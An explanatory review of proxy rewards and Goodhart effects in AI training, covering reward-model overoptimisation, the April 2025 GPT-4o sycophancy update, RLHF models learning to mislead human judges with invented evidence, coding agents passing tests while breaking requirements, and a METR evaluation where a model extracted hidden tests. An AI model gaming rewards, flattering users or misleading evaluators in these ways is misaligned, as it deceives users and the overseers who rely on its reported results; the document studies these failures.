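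The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, although Dawes could compare the two sets for only 23 of the 111 students. A formula with statistically fitted weights reached 0.38 on students outside the data used to fit it. A formula that gave the three measures equal weight reached 0.48.

Dawes's explanation is that experts are good at choosing which variables to look at but bad at combining them, while a simple sum combines them consistently. The method requires that a higher value of each variable predict a better result, whatever the values of the others. It also suits small samples, where fitted weights are unstable. Dawes recommends having at least 15 or 20 cases per variable before trusting fitted weights over equal ones.

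An even cruder formula, how often a couple made love minus how often they argued, predicted whether they were happy. In one study, 2 of 30 happily married couples argued more often than they made love, compared with all 12 unhappy couples. In a later study of 27 people, the formula correlated at 0.40 with their ratings of their own happiness.

These results concern fixed cases, and nobody rewarded the couples for a high score. If a counsellor had, the couples could have raised their scores by never discussing money, which might well have made their marriages worse.

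Wrong weights can do much more harm under optimisation than in prediction. Suppose that *U* = 3*x* + *y* and the proxy is *x* + 1.1*y*. If *x* and *y* are independent and have equal variance, the proxy's correlation with *U* is 0.87, so it predicts *U* well. But an optimiser that maximises the proxy subject to *x* + *y* ≤ 10, with neither feature below zero, will choose *x* = 0 and *y* = 10. This makes *U* 10, the lowest value possible when *x* + *y* = 10, whereas choosing *x* = 10 and *y* = 0 would have made it 30.

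### The angle between a measure and a goal

Economists who study pay have a better way to judge a measure that someone will optimise. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes performance measures by their distortion and risk. Risk comes from noise in the measure. Distortion depends on how the worker's actions affect the measure, compared with how they affect the employer's real objective.

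The measure and the objective each respond to the available actions. We can write each response as a list of numbers, one per action, and draw it as an arrow. If the two arrows point in almost the same direction, effort spent on raising the measure also serves the objective. If they are at a right angle, that effort achieves nothing for the employer, and if the angle is wider, it does harm.

The four-feature case shows how this differs from correlation. Let there be four actions, each of which raises one feature by 1. The two actions that raise the measured features also take *c* from the omitted ones. Across the four actions, the proxy changes by (1, 1, 0, 0) and the full objective by (1 − *c*, 1 − *c*, 1, 1). The cosine of the angle between them is

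(1 − *c*) / √((1 − *c*)² + 1)

| *c* | Past correlation | Net gain per unit of proxy | Cosine | Angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 63° |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 90° |
| 1.5 | 0.71 | −0.5 | −0.45 | 117° |

The correlation and the cosine agree only in the top row, where actions change the features in the same independent way as ordinary variation does. In the other rows, the features still vary independently in the historical data, but the system's actions link them.

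The angle also determines how useful the measure is for setting pay. If measurement is exact and the cost of each kind of effort grows with its square, paying on the proxy at the best rate achieves a share of the ideal surplus equal to the square of the angle's cosine. This share is half when *c* is 0, a fifth when *c* is 0.5 and zero when *c* is 1. This may be why a school system collects test scores but doesn't use them to pay teachers. The scores are informative partly because nobody is working to raise them.

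The angle is harder to find than the correlation, because finding it requires knowing how each action affects the features the proxy omits. For a language model, the actions are all the ways training could change it, and nobody has a complete list of these.

### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, build a definition of reward hacking on the same contrast. They begin with a *reference policy*, some ordinary way of behaving, such as typical human driving. A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation with the true reward over the situations and actions that occur under that policy:

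*r* = E₀[(*P* − *P̄*)(*U* − *Ū*)] / (σₚσᵤ) > 0

Here E₀ is an average under the reference policy, *P̄* and *Ū* are the two rewards' means under it, and σₚ and σᵤ are their standard deviations. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy π₀:

*J*ᵤ(π) < *J*ᵤ(π₀)

The first condition excludes rewards that were never sensible. Training a system on the negative of the true reward would give terrible results, but Laidlaw and colleagues wouldn't call that hacking, because there was no reason to expect better. The second condition sets a threshold for harm by requiring the optimised policy to be worse than the behaviour people already had. By contrast, under the definition that Skalse and colleagues use, a single reversed pair of policies makes a reward hackable, however small the loss.

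One example is the traffic simulation that Pan and colleagues used, in which a few self-driving cars share a motorway with many human drivers and average speed is the proxy for short commutes. In normal driving, high average speed goes with short commutes. But a system that maximises average speed learns to stop its cars on the slip roads, so traffic on the motorway moves freely while the drivers behind the stopped cars never reach it. People rarely stop indefinitely on a slip road, so this behaviour barely affects the correlation between speed and commute time in normal driving.

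Laidlaw and colleagues found the same pattern in four other settings. In one, a simulated robot should water tomatoes, but it also earns proxy reward by standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

| Setting | Reference policy | After optimising the proxy | After training on the true reward |
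|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | not attempted |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

In every setting, the proxy correlated positively with the true reward before optimisation, but optimising it without restraint produced a policy that earned less true reward than the reference policy.

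This doesn't show how often correlated proxies fail, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose settings that researchers already knew were prone to reward hacking. In the chatbot setting, the "true" reward was only a larger reward model. They didn't train a chatbot on it because they found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. The definition of a proxy is also broad, since any positive correlation qualifies. But a stricter threshold wouldn't remove the problem, because a proxy can agree almost perfectly with the true reward in ordinary cases and still have a disastrous optimum.

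### Rare errors with very high scores

A correlation depends mostly on common outcomes, while an optimiser looks for unusual ones with high scores. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask what it will find. They treat the proxy as the full objective plus an error, *P* = *U* + *X*, and show that a great deal depends on how quickly large errors become rare. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding *x* shrinks more slowly than any exponential:

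e^(*tx*) · Pr(*X* > *x*) → ∞ for every *t* > 0

Developers penalise a language model for drifting from the starting model, hoping to keep it where the reward model is accurate. The standard penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the probabilities of the model's outputs have changed. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty can fail completely when the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the starting model, because some policy then has an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

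Training can raise the average score with little KL divergence from the starting model by making very rare, very high-scoring outputs slightly less rare. Suppose the starting model has a probability of 1/*x*² of producing an output with an error of at least *x*. Errors of a million or more then occur once in a trillion outputs. If training makes them occur once in 100,000, the average score rises by at least 10, while the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. If the starting probability were e^(−*x*) instead, making these errors occur once in 100,000 outputs would require a KL divergence of about 10, more than 60,000 times as much.

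A tester who read 1,000 answers from the first of these models would have a 99% chance of seeing nothing unusual. The model would be statistically almost identical to its trusted starting point, and nearly all its answers would be no better than before. Its average score would still be much higher, because all the optimisation would have gone into error in the score. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", although the full objective needn't fall.

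The results are much more encouraging for light-tailed errors. If the error and the full objective are independent and light-tailed, and the full objective has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises the full objective without limit. The same contrast appears when someone keeps only the outcomes that score above a threshold. When the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than the full objective's, raising the threshold eventually gives outcomes no better on average than a random choice.

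Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models. They used one to score 16,000 short texts written by a chatbot, and the scores looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed. The same reward model's scores for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. They also searched for strings with high scores. The best one scored about 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but a chatbot was so unlikely to produce it that using it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by about 13 and the average score by only about 0.02.

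So heavy-tailed error is possible in these reward models but hasn't been observed. The favourable theorems don't settle the matter either, because they assume the error is independent of the full objective, which Kwa and colleagues think is probably false in practice. For example, a reward model that overrates confident answers makes errors that depend on the kind of answer it scores.

### Tests that measure the same features

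Researchers normally test a finished system on data kept out of training. This shows whether the model has memorised its training examples, but if the same raters or the same automatic check score both sets, it won't show that the proxy is missing a feature people care about.

In the earlier four-feature case, with *c* at 1.5, training that raises the proxy by 10 lowers the full objective by 5. The score on a test that measures the same two features as the proxy will rise by 10, and repeating the test on fresh examples will give the same result.

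A broader test can still mislead. Suppose the developers add the third feature to the test, and the loss of 15 falls equally on the two features the proxy omits. The test score still rises by 2.5, because it includes all the gains but only half the losses. Adding the fourth feature would reveal the overall fall, but the developers would have to know that feature existed.

Ulurmak and Kurban reviewed 373 studies and concluded that researchers should treat test scores and training rewards as related measurement problems, since both stand in for something harder to measure. Most of the literature covers them separately. A review they cite found that only 16% of 445 articles on benchmarks (standard tests for models) used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models. Better statistics would show whether a score had really improved, but not whether it measured the right things.

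### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how this happened.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

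Before the release, OpenAI had several sources of evidence about the new model:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users, based on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use | The users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
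| Evaluation of sycophancy before release | None |

The experts hadn't explicitly named sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good results elsewhere. It released the update because the trial users had responded well, but later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it reduced much of the harm by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

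The model looked aligned for several reasons. Thumbs ratings do correlate with quality in ordinary conversations. The user trial relied partly on the same kind of rating that training had just started to reward, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well on it. Users who enjoy agreement will also have trouble noticing when it is unwarranted. The experts' impressions were the only check that could detect a feature nobody had thought to measure, but they were also the easiest evidence to discount.

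The tests did not cover sycophancy, even though OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, as quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Someone who presses thumbs-up after reading encouraging advice doesn't yet know how the advice will turn out.

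Adding a signal to a proxy can make the proxy worse if the weights shift too far. In this case, the new signal contained real information about what users wanted, but adding it reduced the influence of the other signals.

All of this is OpenAI's own account, and OpenAI describes its explanation of the cause as an early assessment. OpenAI reports no experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much that signal contributed.

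### Judges who approve what they cannot check

The last reason partial overlap looks like alignment is that human judges can miss the difference. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists five bottlenecks in people's supervision of AI, including limited attention and too little expertise to verify the work.

Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that judges approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. They approve 60% of answers overall. If training only makes the wrong answers more convincing, so that judges approve 60% of them, overall approval rises to 70%. The model seems to have improved by ten percentage points. Collecting more ratings would make that figure more precise, but it wouldn't reveal that half the answers are still wrong.

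In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens in practice. They chose two tasks with known answers so that they could compare judges' beliefs with the truth.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained the model against two reward models. One had learned from general preferences between chatbots' answers, and the other from people's judgements of arguments in this kind of task.

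In the second task, a model wrote short programs. Wen and colleagues had too little human data to fit a reward model, but a pilot study had found that people checked programs with two or three simple tests of their own. So they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. The real standard was to pass all the tests, about 34 per problem on average.

They then recruited 35 experienced readers and ten students with experience in Python as judges. The readers had three minutes for each question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes for each program and could run it. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

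| Training reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Approval of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely changed. The last column uses only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which problems it solved can't explain the rise.

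Error rates rose for at least 71% of the judges in each setting, so a few gullible judges don't seem to explain the increase. Carelessness doesn't seem to explain it either, since readers used their full three minutes with both models, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. When Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself, their correctness improved and they misled judges far less often.

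After training, the question-answering model supported its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. The programming model's code became harder to read, with fewer separate functions, so judges had to rely more on their own tests. Wrong programs from the trained model often passed all the judges' tests. In one example, its program passed every test the judge wrote but only 26.8% of the official ones. The untrained model's program passed 58.3% of the official tests but often failed the judge's first test.

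### The dispute over the experiment

Wen and colleagues attributed these results to standard training practices. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They had planned to build on the experiment but noticed that their trained models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

They traced this to the code, which cut each passage to 482 tokens during training. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened passages, and it judged that 86–88% of the questions had become unanswerable. The reward models didn't receive the passage and scored each argument using only the question, the two possible answers and the argument itself. Because the model usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward couldn't depend on correctness, learning to sound convincing was almost the only way to score higher.

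Chandna and colleagues reran the setting with the general reward model. They gave the full passage to both the reward model and the language model, used a newer language model that could fit it, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stagnated in the original. When they shortened the passages again and withheld them from the reward model, while keeping the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. But it didn't fall as the reward rose, so the shortened passages may not account for the whole original result.

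In a reply printed in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues argue that many developers shorten texts to save computing power. They say they deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long article.

Given that defence, the experiment is a reasonable demonstration of what happens when an evaluator can't check for truth, but it isn't good evidence about ordinary training. The original paper mentioned neither restriction. The rerun suggests that including the passage, which provides some information about truth, is enough for training on the same kind of preferences to improve accuracy substantially. However, Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the study with human judges.

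The programming result is harder to dismiss. The experiment's code also cut off about a third of the programming problems and limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable ones. But Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The reward depended on two easy tests, and the judges also wrote easy tests, so a program could pass both sets of tests without being correct.

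## Evidence from models trained on preference scores and on tests

Suppose the traveller had mentioned the suitcase and still ended up on a flight that didn't take it. The assistant might have ignored that part of the request, or it might have tried to add the suitcase and failed to work the airline's booking form. A better objective would help only in the first case.

The same ambiguity arises when a narrow score differs from a fuller judgement of the same outputs. The score may omit something people care about, or the system may lack the skill to provide it. Lack of skill can't be the whole explanation if the model gave better answers earlier in training, or gives them as soon as someone states the missing requirement. The fuller judgement also needs checking, since it is nearly always another proxy.

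### A reward model in place of people

Tracking how quality changes as a model trains against a reward model takes many human ratings, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network. It compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always picked the answer it scored higher. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these choices to serve as the proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

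They optimised in two ways. Best-of-*n* sampling draws *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. They measured how far each method had gone by the KL divergence from the starting model, in units called nats. For best-of-*n*, the divergence depends only on *n*:

KL = log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

If *d* is the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fit the gold score *R* well:

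best-of-*n*: *R* = *d*(α − β*d*)

reinforcement learning: *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy. In the first formula, α sets how fast the gold score rises at the start, and β sets how soon it turns down. If α = 1 and β = 0.25 (values invented for illustration), the gold score peaks at 1 when *d* is 2, which is a divergence of 4 nats and takes about 147 answers per prompt. It returns to its starting level when *d* is 4, which takes about 24 million answers per prompt. Halving β doubles the peak and moves it to 16 nats.

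Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, about 6 nats. They then tested it on a run up to *n* = 60,000, about 10 nats, so the fit isn't just a curve drawn through results they already had. They also varied the set-up:

| What they varied | Effect |
|---|---|
| Size of the proxy reward model | Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score held up for longer |
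| Number of comparisons | Below about 2,000, proxies did barely better than guessing; above that, more data gave higher gold scores |
| Size of the language model (1.2 or 6 billion parameters) | The larger model gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence |
| Penalty for KL divergence | It worked like stopping early and gave no better gold score at a given divergence |

The result for language models of different sizes is surprising, because one might expect a more capable model to find a proxy's mistakes sooner. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, both small by current standards.

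Random error in the proxy doesn't explain why the gold score falls, because independent, normally distributed error would only have made the gains smaller. Gao and colleagues think the fall comes mostly from extremal Goodhart, as training reaches kinds of answer the proxy never learned to score. They compare this to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the proxy omits some features. The comparison is loose, because Gao and colleagues' proxies received the same prompts and answers as the gold model, with no features withheld, and had only learned imperfectly how it weighs them.

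Lack of skill doesn't explain the fall either, since the same language model had a higher gold score earlier in the run.

The gold model is itself a proxy fitted to human comparisons, so the experiment measures how far one reward model departs from another. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people intend. In its explanation of this research, OpenAI also notes that human preferences can fail to measure what matters. It adds that in tasks such as summarising, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

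### Curves with other shapes

The same rise and fall occurs with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models on rubric scores, which give marks for meeting written criteria, and then tested them on questions from outside the training data. In medicine, both scores rose until about step 240, when the outside score peaked at 31.2%. The training score later reached 72%, while the outside score fell to about 28% by step 600. In science, the outside score fell 22 points from its peak. The outside scores are benchmark results and therefore also proxies, but their earlier peaks again show that the models had been capable of better results.

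Wahi cites work by Khalaf and colleagues (2025) on methods that select among a model's answers without retraining it. With these methods, true quality may improve throughout, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on the conditions.

A legal reasoning model shows how quickly a decline can begin. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run of 476 steps and reports accuracy at three early points on 84 questions kept out of training:

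| Step | KL divergence (nats) | Proxy reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

The fall between steps 15 and 45 amounts to only 14 questions, but a larger comparison confirms it. Over the whole run, accuracy on 320 held-out examples dropped by 43 percentage points. The model went from wrong to right on four examples and from right to wrong on 141, which it clearly had the skill to answer.

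Accuracy had started falling at a KL divergence of less than 0.01 nats, over a thousand times below the 10 nats that OpenAI reported for other tasks. A KL limit that is safe for one reward can therefore be too loose for another.

The reward was also a poor proxy from early in training. Across roughly 15,000 reward calculations, its correlation with correctness stayed near zero and was often negative. Laidlaw and colleagues require a positive correlation under ordinary behaviour before they call a reward a proxy, and this one may not have qualified. The paper's subtitle calls the behaviour "strategic abstention", which suggests that some of the lost accuracy came from avoiding a definite answer. Accuracy is also a narrow standard, since a client would want sound reasoning too, but it was enough to reveal the failure here.

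### Length and style

As the legal model's accuracy fell, its answers grew by 86 words and contained more citations and legal jargon. A score for how lawyerly they looked rose from 0.84 to 0.98, close to its maximum.

Length causes similar problems in general-purpose chatbots. The 2025 survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* reports that users tend to prefer longer answers and that reward models learn this preference. Many evaluations now correct for length as a result. Gao and colleagues had also seen trained models write very long answers when short ones would have been better. Wang and colleagues call traits like length and deferential formatting "survivor features" because they survive compression into one score.

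Wahi reports a case in which an automatic search changed only the prompt, not the model. The revised prompt raised the model's score from 23.1% to 80.0% on a measure of how well its explanations matched the reference explanations. The model had only copied the expected wording and was no more precise at identifying defects.

Longer answers are often more informative, so favouring length isn't always a mistake. It clearly was in the legal case, because accuracy was measured separately and fell as the answers grew. Without a separate measure, a reward model's preference for length could be justified for some answers and not for others, and we can't tell which from the average length.

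### Code that passes its tests

Researchers have also compared automatic tests of code with human review. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent running Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' own developers had spent 20 minutes to four hours on each task. The agent never saw the original developer's tests, which METR ran on its code. METR then reviewed 15 of the attempts by hand to judge whether the project could merge the code (add it to the shared codebase) without substantial further work.

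The agent passed all the tests on 38% of its attempts, give or take 19 points. METR judged none of the 15 attempts it reviewed ready to merge. It recorded these problems:

| Problem | Attempts that failed the tests (11) | Attempts that passed the tests (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests for the new code | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
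| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other code quality, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

Apart from errors in core functionality, each problem was about as common in attempts that passed the tests as in those that failed. The test result therefore gave little information about documentation, test coverage or style, although four passing attempts are too few to be sure. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a passing attempt, about a third of the average time the original developers spent on a task.

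METR's own staff did the reviews, so the fuller judgement was their estimate of what the maintainers (the people who run each project) would accept. Both projects are large and mature, with stricter standards for documentation and testing than most software.

The tests didn't cover documentation or style, but that doesn't explain why the agent neglected them. METR suggests that training on automatic checks may make models better at work that can be checked automatically than at other work. The study can't confirm this because it tested a finished model. A direct test would compare a model's documentation before and after that kind of training. METR also notes that many of the problems might be easy to fix, for example by telling the agent that it forgot the documentation.

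### What maintainers rejected

In March 2026, METR (2026) published a larger comparison with actual maintainers, using SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 proposed changes written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or a model had written each change.

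The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this figure to adjust for how strict and inconsistent the reviews were. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%.

After this adjustment, the models' merge rate was on average 24 percentage points below their test pass rate, compared with 35 points without it. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that passed the tests, even allowing for noise in their decisions.

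The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason. Some changes had poor code quality, because they were too verbose or didn't follow the project's standards. Some broke other code. Others failed to solve the original problem, which the tests were supposed to check. So the tests left out features such as fit with the codebase, and they were also an imperfect measure of whether a change solved the problem.

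The features that the tests left out didn't consistently decline from one model to the next. Claude 4 Opus passed the maintainers' review hardly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but many changes that would previously have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly in code quality. Its developer may have trained for quality in other ways, or the skills that help a model pass tests may also help it write cleaner code. Either explanation would fit the theory, since leaving out a feature is most dangerous when it competes with the features that the score includes.

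There is weak evidence that merge rates are improving more slowly than test scores, by about 9.6 percentage points a year. When METR looked only at models that were the best available at release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

METR's study measures the gap reliably but doesn't establish its cause. METR doesn't claim that the models were unable to satisfy a maintainer. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after a review, and better instructions might have solved many of the problems.

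A maintainer's decision is also a proxy. These maintainers judged old issues without their usual automatic checks, and METR asked them not to penalise missing tests. They also rejected about a third of the human changes their own projects had accepted. Still, their decisions reflect far more of what a software project needs than the benchmark's tests do.

### Requirements that the tests never checked

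*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined more recent models on five coding benchmarks. Its system uses an AI agent to compare each passing solution with the task description. When the agent suspects that a solution breaks a requirement, it writes a new test. The test counts against the solution only if the benchmark's reference solution passes it and a second AI agent agrees that the description requires the behaviour being tested.

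Of 4,487 solutions that had passed the original tests, 1,545 (34.4%) failed at least one valid new test. The overall success rate fell from 50.6% to 33.2%.

Two of the examples show different causes. In one task, the solution had to produce a smaller compressed file, but the test checked only the file's length. A model shortened the file by cutting off the end of the data, which made the file invalid. In the other, a model wrote code to assign new values to parts of a list. The code failed when the new values came from the same list, because it overwrote some of them before reading them. The first solution exploited the test, while the second may have been an oversight. The 34.4% includes both kinds, so it isn't a rate of reward hacking.

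Yao and colleagues separate these cases from tasks with unclear descriptions. In one such task, the output path could contain a colon, but the description didn't make clear how to handle it. Many solutions didn't support such paths, but Yao and colleagues blamed the description and didn't count those solutions as failures.

The new tests are still proxies. They depend on the reference solution being correct and on AI agents to interpret the task, and they check only how the code behaves. A solution could pass all of them and still lack documentation, a problem METR found. The 34.4% and METR's figure of roughly a half therefore measure different shortfalls, and the second can't be used to check the first.

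### One model, two time horizons

A scoring rule can also leave out how a model reached its result. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

The result depended heavily on how METR scored cheating. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained code designed to reveal the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent software.

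| How METR scored cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same set of attempts. METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement.

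Counting cheating as success credits the model with a result that nobody would want in real work. Counting it as failure may understate the model's ability, because a model that found a shortcut might also have been able to do the task properly. Leaving the attempts out removes the evidence on several of the longest and most informative tasks. The data can't show whether the model cheated because it lacked the skill or because cheating was easier.

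The stricter rule is also a proxy, since it depends on how many cheating attempts METR detects and what METR counts as cheating. METR adds that the wording of the task and other instructions can change how often a model cheats. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond those of the best existing models.

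### A request as a projection of intent

A user's request is a proxy too, and Belenky and colleagues describe how it loses information. The user starts with an intent, *I*, and writes a prompt, *P*, which is a "lossy projection" of it. The system then works from *P*:

*I* → *P* → solution

A user's intent includes which alternatives they have already rejected and why, but prompts seldom mention these. Someone who asks an agent to make a program fast, for example, may have ruled out making it impossible to maintain. Someone who asks for high test coverage doesn't want tests that run every line and check nothing. Each time an agent takes a shortcut like these, Belenky and colleagues propose asking what the request left out that made the shortcut the best way to satisfy it.

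*Intent Signal Theory* (2026) gives a similar account and adds that users leave some things out of their prompts because they assume the model will infer them. Evaluations make this gap between the prompt and what the user wanted harder to see, because they usually compare the answer only with the prompt.

The comparison with rewards is useful but incomplete, because an assistant, unlike a reward model, can ask what the person meant or look for clues in the files and messages it can access. These accounts also don't measure how often the gap matters.

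### How often agents miss the purpose

Measuring this requires distinguishing what the user failed to say from what the agent failed to do. *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for simulated users, labels each unmet requirement as *unsaid*, *dropped* or *done wrong*. If the traveller never mentions the suitcase, the requirement is unsaid. If the traveller mentions it but the assistant does nothing about it, the requirement is dropped. If the assistant tries to add the suitcase but books the wrong allowance, the requirement is done wrong, which is the only label that clearly indicates a lack of skill.

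The benchmark also collects a satisfaction rating from the simulated user when the agent finishes. For tasks that change something on a website, it collects a second rating after showing the user what changed. Comparing the two ratings could reveal work that looks satisfactory only until someone checks it. But a language model simulates the user, so these ratings are also a proxy for what people want.

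Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, tested unstated requirements directly. They gave 16 models 205 simulated tasks, most of them everyday actions on a phone:

| Type of unstated requirement | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goals implied by context | 70 | Silencing a phone during a medical appointment may need an exception for emergency contacts |
| Avoiding irreversible harm | 56 | Deleting old documents shouldn't remove files that have no backup |
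| Privacy and security | 46 | Forwarding an email thread to a supplier shouldn't reveal internal comments on pricing |
| Accessibility | 33 | Setting up video calls for a user with impaired vision should include larger text |

The agent could discover each requirement by exploring the simulated phone. The best model, GPT-5.2-pro, met every criterion in 48.3% of the tasks.

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter revised the tasks until a leading model failed, and kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. This selection lowers the scores, so they don't imply that agents miss the purpose of half of all ordinary requests. It also ensures that each task was within some model's ability. One language model simulated the phone and another judged the results, though the judge's verdicts agreed closely with those of human annotators on a sample. The pass rate doesn't distinguish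 an agent that never noticed a requirement from one that noticed it and handled it badly.

Systems that answer only the literal request often miss what the user needs. *AURA* (2026) tested 100 questions that don't state the user's underlying need. Someone who asks where a colleague is, for example, may really want to know whether the colleague is free. A system that answered only the literal question scored 0.22 out of 1 for meeting the hidden need. An ordinary agent that could look things up scored 0.73, and one that explicitly tried to infer the user's intent scored 0.80, so most of the improvement came without a special method for inferring intent. A small language model did the scoring, and it could be wrong about what a user needs.

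Skill can also make a harmless failure look like good judgement. *Just Do It!?* (2025) tested whether computer-using agents press on with a goal when they should stop, because the context makes it inappropriate, the request is ambiguous or the goals contradict each other. A prompt that told the agents to consider the context still left high rates of this behaviour:

| Model | Pursued the goal blindly | Completed it |
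|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 52.1% | 34.4% |
| o4-mini | 78.8% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 21.1% |

Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the three, had the worst rate of blind pursuit but completed the fewest of these tasks. Someone who counted only completed harm would rank it the safest. If it became more skilled without becoming more attentive to what users want, it would do more damage. All three models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current agents.

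*They Infer What You Meant* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that models can miss a purpose they are able to recognise. It found that models represent a user's intent internally more reliably than they act on it. In a test with 60 examples, stating the intent explicitly raised the share of answers that respected it to 93%. Adjusting the model's internal activity along the direction that represents the intent, without changing the prompt, raised the share to 98%, though the difference between the two methods could be due to chance. Using both raised it to 100%. The models therefore had the information and the skill, but didn't use them reliably without one of these interventions.

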